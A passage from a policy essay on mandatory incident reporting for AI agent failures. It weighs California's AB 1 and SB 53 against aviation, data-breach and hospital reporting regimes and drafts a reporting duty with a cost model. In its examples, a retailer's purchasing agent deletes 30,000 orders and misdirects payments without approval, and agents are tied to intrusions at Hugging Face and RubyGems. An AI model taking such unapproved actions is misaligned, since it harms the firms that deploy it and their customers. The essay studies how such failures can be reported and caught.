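AB 1 would partly address this by reserving its strictest rules for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. That test would also cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue, which is not subject to SB 53's penalties today. Mowshowitz answers the charge of favouritism by pointing out that the bill's main restrictions would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a good answer for now, but lawmakers may have to revisit the threshold, since the legislature acknowledges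 in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

### One deadline or two

Early incident reports usually contain errors, but waiting for a complete report can leave people in danger for longer. EU aviation law addresses this by requiring reports in stages. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others report listed events to their organisation within 72 hours. The organisation then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If it finds a safety risk, it sends the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the first report and should normally finish its analysis within three months.

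Arnold and Llerena recommend something similar for AI. When a quick report would interfere with repairs, the developer would send a simple notice and provide the details once it had resolved the incident or when officials asked for them. They think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, could have relaxed deadlines, and only the most severe would require a fast response.

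AB 1's 24-hour deadline is much stricter than that. It is practical if developers can file a first report before they know the cause, but a developer that had to explain the cause within a day would probably let its lawyers write something vague. OpenAI could probably have met the deadline with a short notice after the Hugging Face intrusion, since it told the public a day after discovering its role.

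The notice should also start a duty to preserve evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up slowly. They propose that a full report on a security incident cover the agent's memory, its tools, how independently it was working, and its messages with other agents. Although few firms could assemble all this in three days, any firm can stop deleting these records within that time.

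### Confidential or public reports

The best evidence for telling people about failures comes from US breach notification laws. States adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could compare states with and without them in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011). They used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and allowed for lasting differences between states and for national trends. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

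This benefit is modest. The researchers cite an estimate that breaches caused up to 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the laws may have prevented about 2% of the total. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because a law that warns people about identity theft may lead more of them to complain.

Notification can help victims protect themselves, for example by closing an account, and firms may improve their security to avoid the embarrassment. The first effect is a good reason to notify people whenever they can act on the information. The retailer's customers need to know that their orders are gone so that they can order again. Knowing that an AI agent deleted the orders helps them much less.

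Other companies that use the same agent need to know what caused the failure, but they can learn this without the retailer's name. ASRS removes identifying details from its reports and publishes many of them in a searchable database. Removing these details keeps reports anonymous because there are thousands of flights a day. It should also work for deployers, as long as many firms use similar agents.

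Anonymity won't work for frontier developers because there are so few of them that readers could work out which one reported. A better compromise for them is to delay publication until the flaw is fixed and then name the company. Naming a developer is also less likely to discourage it from reporting when outsiders may well expose the failure anyway.

Confidential reports can leak. Experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about data leaks and attacks on the reporting system. In January 2024, for example, hackers got into a system where CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, stored security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had taken the data, but it could not rule out that they had seen it.

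An authority can limit the damage by collecting less. A first notice needs no customer names, passwords or logs. If officials need the logs, they can inspect them at the firm.

Secrecy becomes harmful if the information stays in one office. Arnold and Llerena want officials to pass serious cases to legislators, the federal government and close allies, and to warn companies with the same vulnerability. They also point out that outside experts learned a lot from public facts about the Hugging Face intrusion, which they could not have done if the report had been confidential.

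### Protecting those who report

A government may want incident reports to help an industry learn from them, or to punish those responsible. Wei and Heim compared nine industries and found that few reporting systems serve both purposes, because firms that expect a fine for reporting keep quiet. They suggest a separate system for each purpose.

ASRS is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA pays for it, but NASA, the space agency, runs it:

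1. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident sends NASA a report within ten days.
2. NASA removes the pilot's name and returns a dated slip as proof of the report.
3. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can show the slip and normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence.

The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot loses it for five years after the FAA finds a violation. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976. Many pilots probably file them more for the protection than out of public spirit, but the warnings are useful either way.

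ASRS had no comparison group, so its popularity doesn't show how much the protection matters. Better evidence comes from Denmark, which guaranteed in 2001 that air traffic controllers who reported mistakes would not be punished. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The same reform made reports confidential and made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone. It does show that the earlier figure of 15 was a very poor measure of how many mistakes controllers made.

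Regulation 376/2014 brought similar protection to the whole EU. Authorities generally may not prosecute an unintended violation that they know about only from a report, and employers may not punish the person who reported it. Neither rule applies to wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk.

These rules protect individuals, but a company usually decides whether to report an agent failure. The FAA also runs a programme that spares airlines a fine if they promptly disclose and correct a violation. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for days, on 1,451 flights, and an FAA supervisor allowed this. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A firm that keeps running a dangerous agent after it reports a failure should also lose its protection.

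A law can protect firms that report incidents and still let victims sue careless ones. Lawmakers can keep a report out of court without hiding the facts, as legal privilege does with a lawyer's analysis. Once the reporting duty in CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, takes effect, plaintiffs will not be able to use a company's report as evidence, but they will still be able to demand the company's logs.

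California is moving in a different direction. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI based partly on the company's own admissions, and Mowshowitz reports that Bonta is also a co-sponsor of AB 1. The bill would strengthen protection for whistleblowers, but Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions no leniency for companies that report promptly. Other developers' lawyers may therefore advise against similar admissions. Bonta may be right to sue, but it would be wise to let companies report to an office that has no part in such lawsuits.

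### Penalties and the chance of detection

A penalty has no effect on a firm that doesn't know it has something to report. Evidence from American hospitals suggests this is common. For *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, doctors reviewed the records of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who had been in hospital in October 2008 and looked for harm caused by medical care.

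About 12% of the harmful events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only 1% of all the harmful events, or about one in twelve of those the law covered. The hospitals' internal systems had also missed most of the rest, so the main problem was that hospitals failed to notice harm, not that they hid it.

California's own agencies have had a similar problem. They must declare each year whether they use high-risk automated decision systems. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they declared none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they should have declared the year before. Firms may be even less likely to report failures than agencies are to report use, because firms have share prices to protect and a brief failure is harder to notice than a system in daily use.

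OpenAI's request for compulsory monitoring is important because a wider definition of an incident and a shorter reporting deadline will produce few extra reports from a developer that doesn't monitor its agents. Deployers could do much simpler checks, such as a daily comparison of the payments an agent made with the invoices it received.

Officials also need a way to find out what firms have not told them. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. The state's November recommendations include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Neither would be practical for thousands of retailers, but random inspections of a small share of them might be.

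A reporting rule can also weaken testing, because the easiest way for developers to avoid reporting problems is to look for them less carefully. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum standards for risk assessments. AB 1 would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before they use a frontier model internally and again before they release it. Officials can help by never treating the number of reports as a measure of how dangerous a company is, since a developer that reports 80 minor failures may be far more careful than one that reports none.

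### Reports from outsiders

When a firm stays silent, an outsider's report may be the only one. Aviation makes it easy for different people to report. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and dispatchers. For medicines, the US instead has a single system with different forms for different kinds of reporter.

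One system with several forms seems better for agent incidents, because most outsiders won't know which kind of company is responsible. A website owner could report unexplained traffic without knowing whose agent caused it. RubyGems could have filed such a report in May 2026, four months before researchers traced the attack to OpenAI. An authority that received similar complaints from several websites could have asked the developers to check their logs.

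Outside researchers also need some protection, because a company could threaten to sue them for testing its product. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a legal safe harbour that would protect outside evaluators from such claims if they follow agreed rules.

Open channels also attract false reports, and an AI agent can write thousands of them overnight. The authority could prioritize reports that include evidence and ask senders to confirm a contact address. Someone who fears for their job should still be able to hide their name from their employer.

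### A draft duty for the retailer

These terms would cover the retailer whose purchasing agent deleted 30,000 orders and paid €400,000 to the wrong suppliers:

| Term | Draft rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who reports | Any deployer whose agent can cause more than €100,000 of losses in a day, and the vendor once it knows of the failure |
| Trigger | An agent does something nobody approved and causes losses above €100,000 or affects more than 1,000 people; near misses of that size go in a quarterly table |
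| Deadlines | A half-page notice within 72 hours of discovery and a full report within 30 days |
| Recipient | An office with no power to impose fines, which returns a dated receipt |
| Confidentiality | The office publishes an account without names; nobody can use the report in court, but logs and internal messages remain available as evidence |
| Protection | No fine for the failure itself if the firm reports on time and stops the agent, unless it acted deliberately or recklessly; no retaliation against staff |
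| Detection | Firms keep logs for three years, and a separate regulator inspects 2% of deployers each year |
| Penalty for not reporting | Up to €4 million |
| Outsiders | Anyone may report, and the office must reply |

If staff find the damage at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, the notice is due by 8 a.m. on Friday. The retailer also tells customers which orders it lost. The vendor gets a copy of the notice and adds what it knows about the model. If an inspector later finds the deletions in the logs, the retailer shows its receipt for the notice.

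Whether the retailer would obey depends on the costs. In the earlier comparison, public disclosure cost it €2 million (D) and exposure after concealment cost €5 million (K). Suppose the two reports cost €60,000 to produce. They also add five percentage points to the chance that the failure becomes public, because the office might leak them or someone might recognise the retailer in the anonymous account. Five percent of €2 million is €100,000, so reporting costs €160,000 more than doing nothing.

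If the retailer stays silent and the failure comes out, it pays the fine (F) and suffers any extra damage from having hidden the failure (K − D). Reporting is cheaper when:

p × (F + K − D) > €160,000

| Chance of exposure (p) | Expected cost of hiding the failure, if concealment does €3 million of extra damage | The same, if concealment does no extra damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | €700,000 | €400,000 |
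| 5% | €350,000 | €200,000 |
| 4% | €280,000 | €160,000 |
| 2% | €140,000 | €80,000 |

At a 5% chance of exposure, reporting costs the retailer less than concealment in both columns. The second column, which assumes concealment does no extra damage, matters because the share-price evidence for such damage is weak. Even there, a fine of €3.2 million would be enough to make the two choices cost the same. A rule requiring the retailer to disclose the failure publicly would need a fine of €35 million at the same chance of exposure, even assuming concealment does extra damage.

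Without a concealment penalty, the rule stops working if p falls below 4%. Inspections should keep p above that level. At 2% a year for the three years that the retailer keeps its logs, the chance of at least one inspection is about 5.9%. Even if inspectors missed three failures in ten, p would be about 4.1%, without counting the chance that an employee, a supplier or the vendor reveals the failure first.

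This result depends most on confidentiality. If reporting raised the chance of publicity by 15 percentage points instead of five, it would cost the retailer €360,000. Without a concealment penalty, p would then have to be at least 9%. An office that leaked often would soon receive few reports, and raising the fine would work less well than fixing the leaks.

The retailer's staff could hardly overlook 30,000 missing orders. But an agent that paid the wrong supplier €400 a day would take 1,000 days to lose the same €400,000, and perhaps nobody would notice. The threat of a fine cannot make a firm report a failure it hasn't noticed, but a daily check of payments against invoices could catch this one in the first week.
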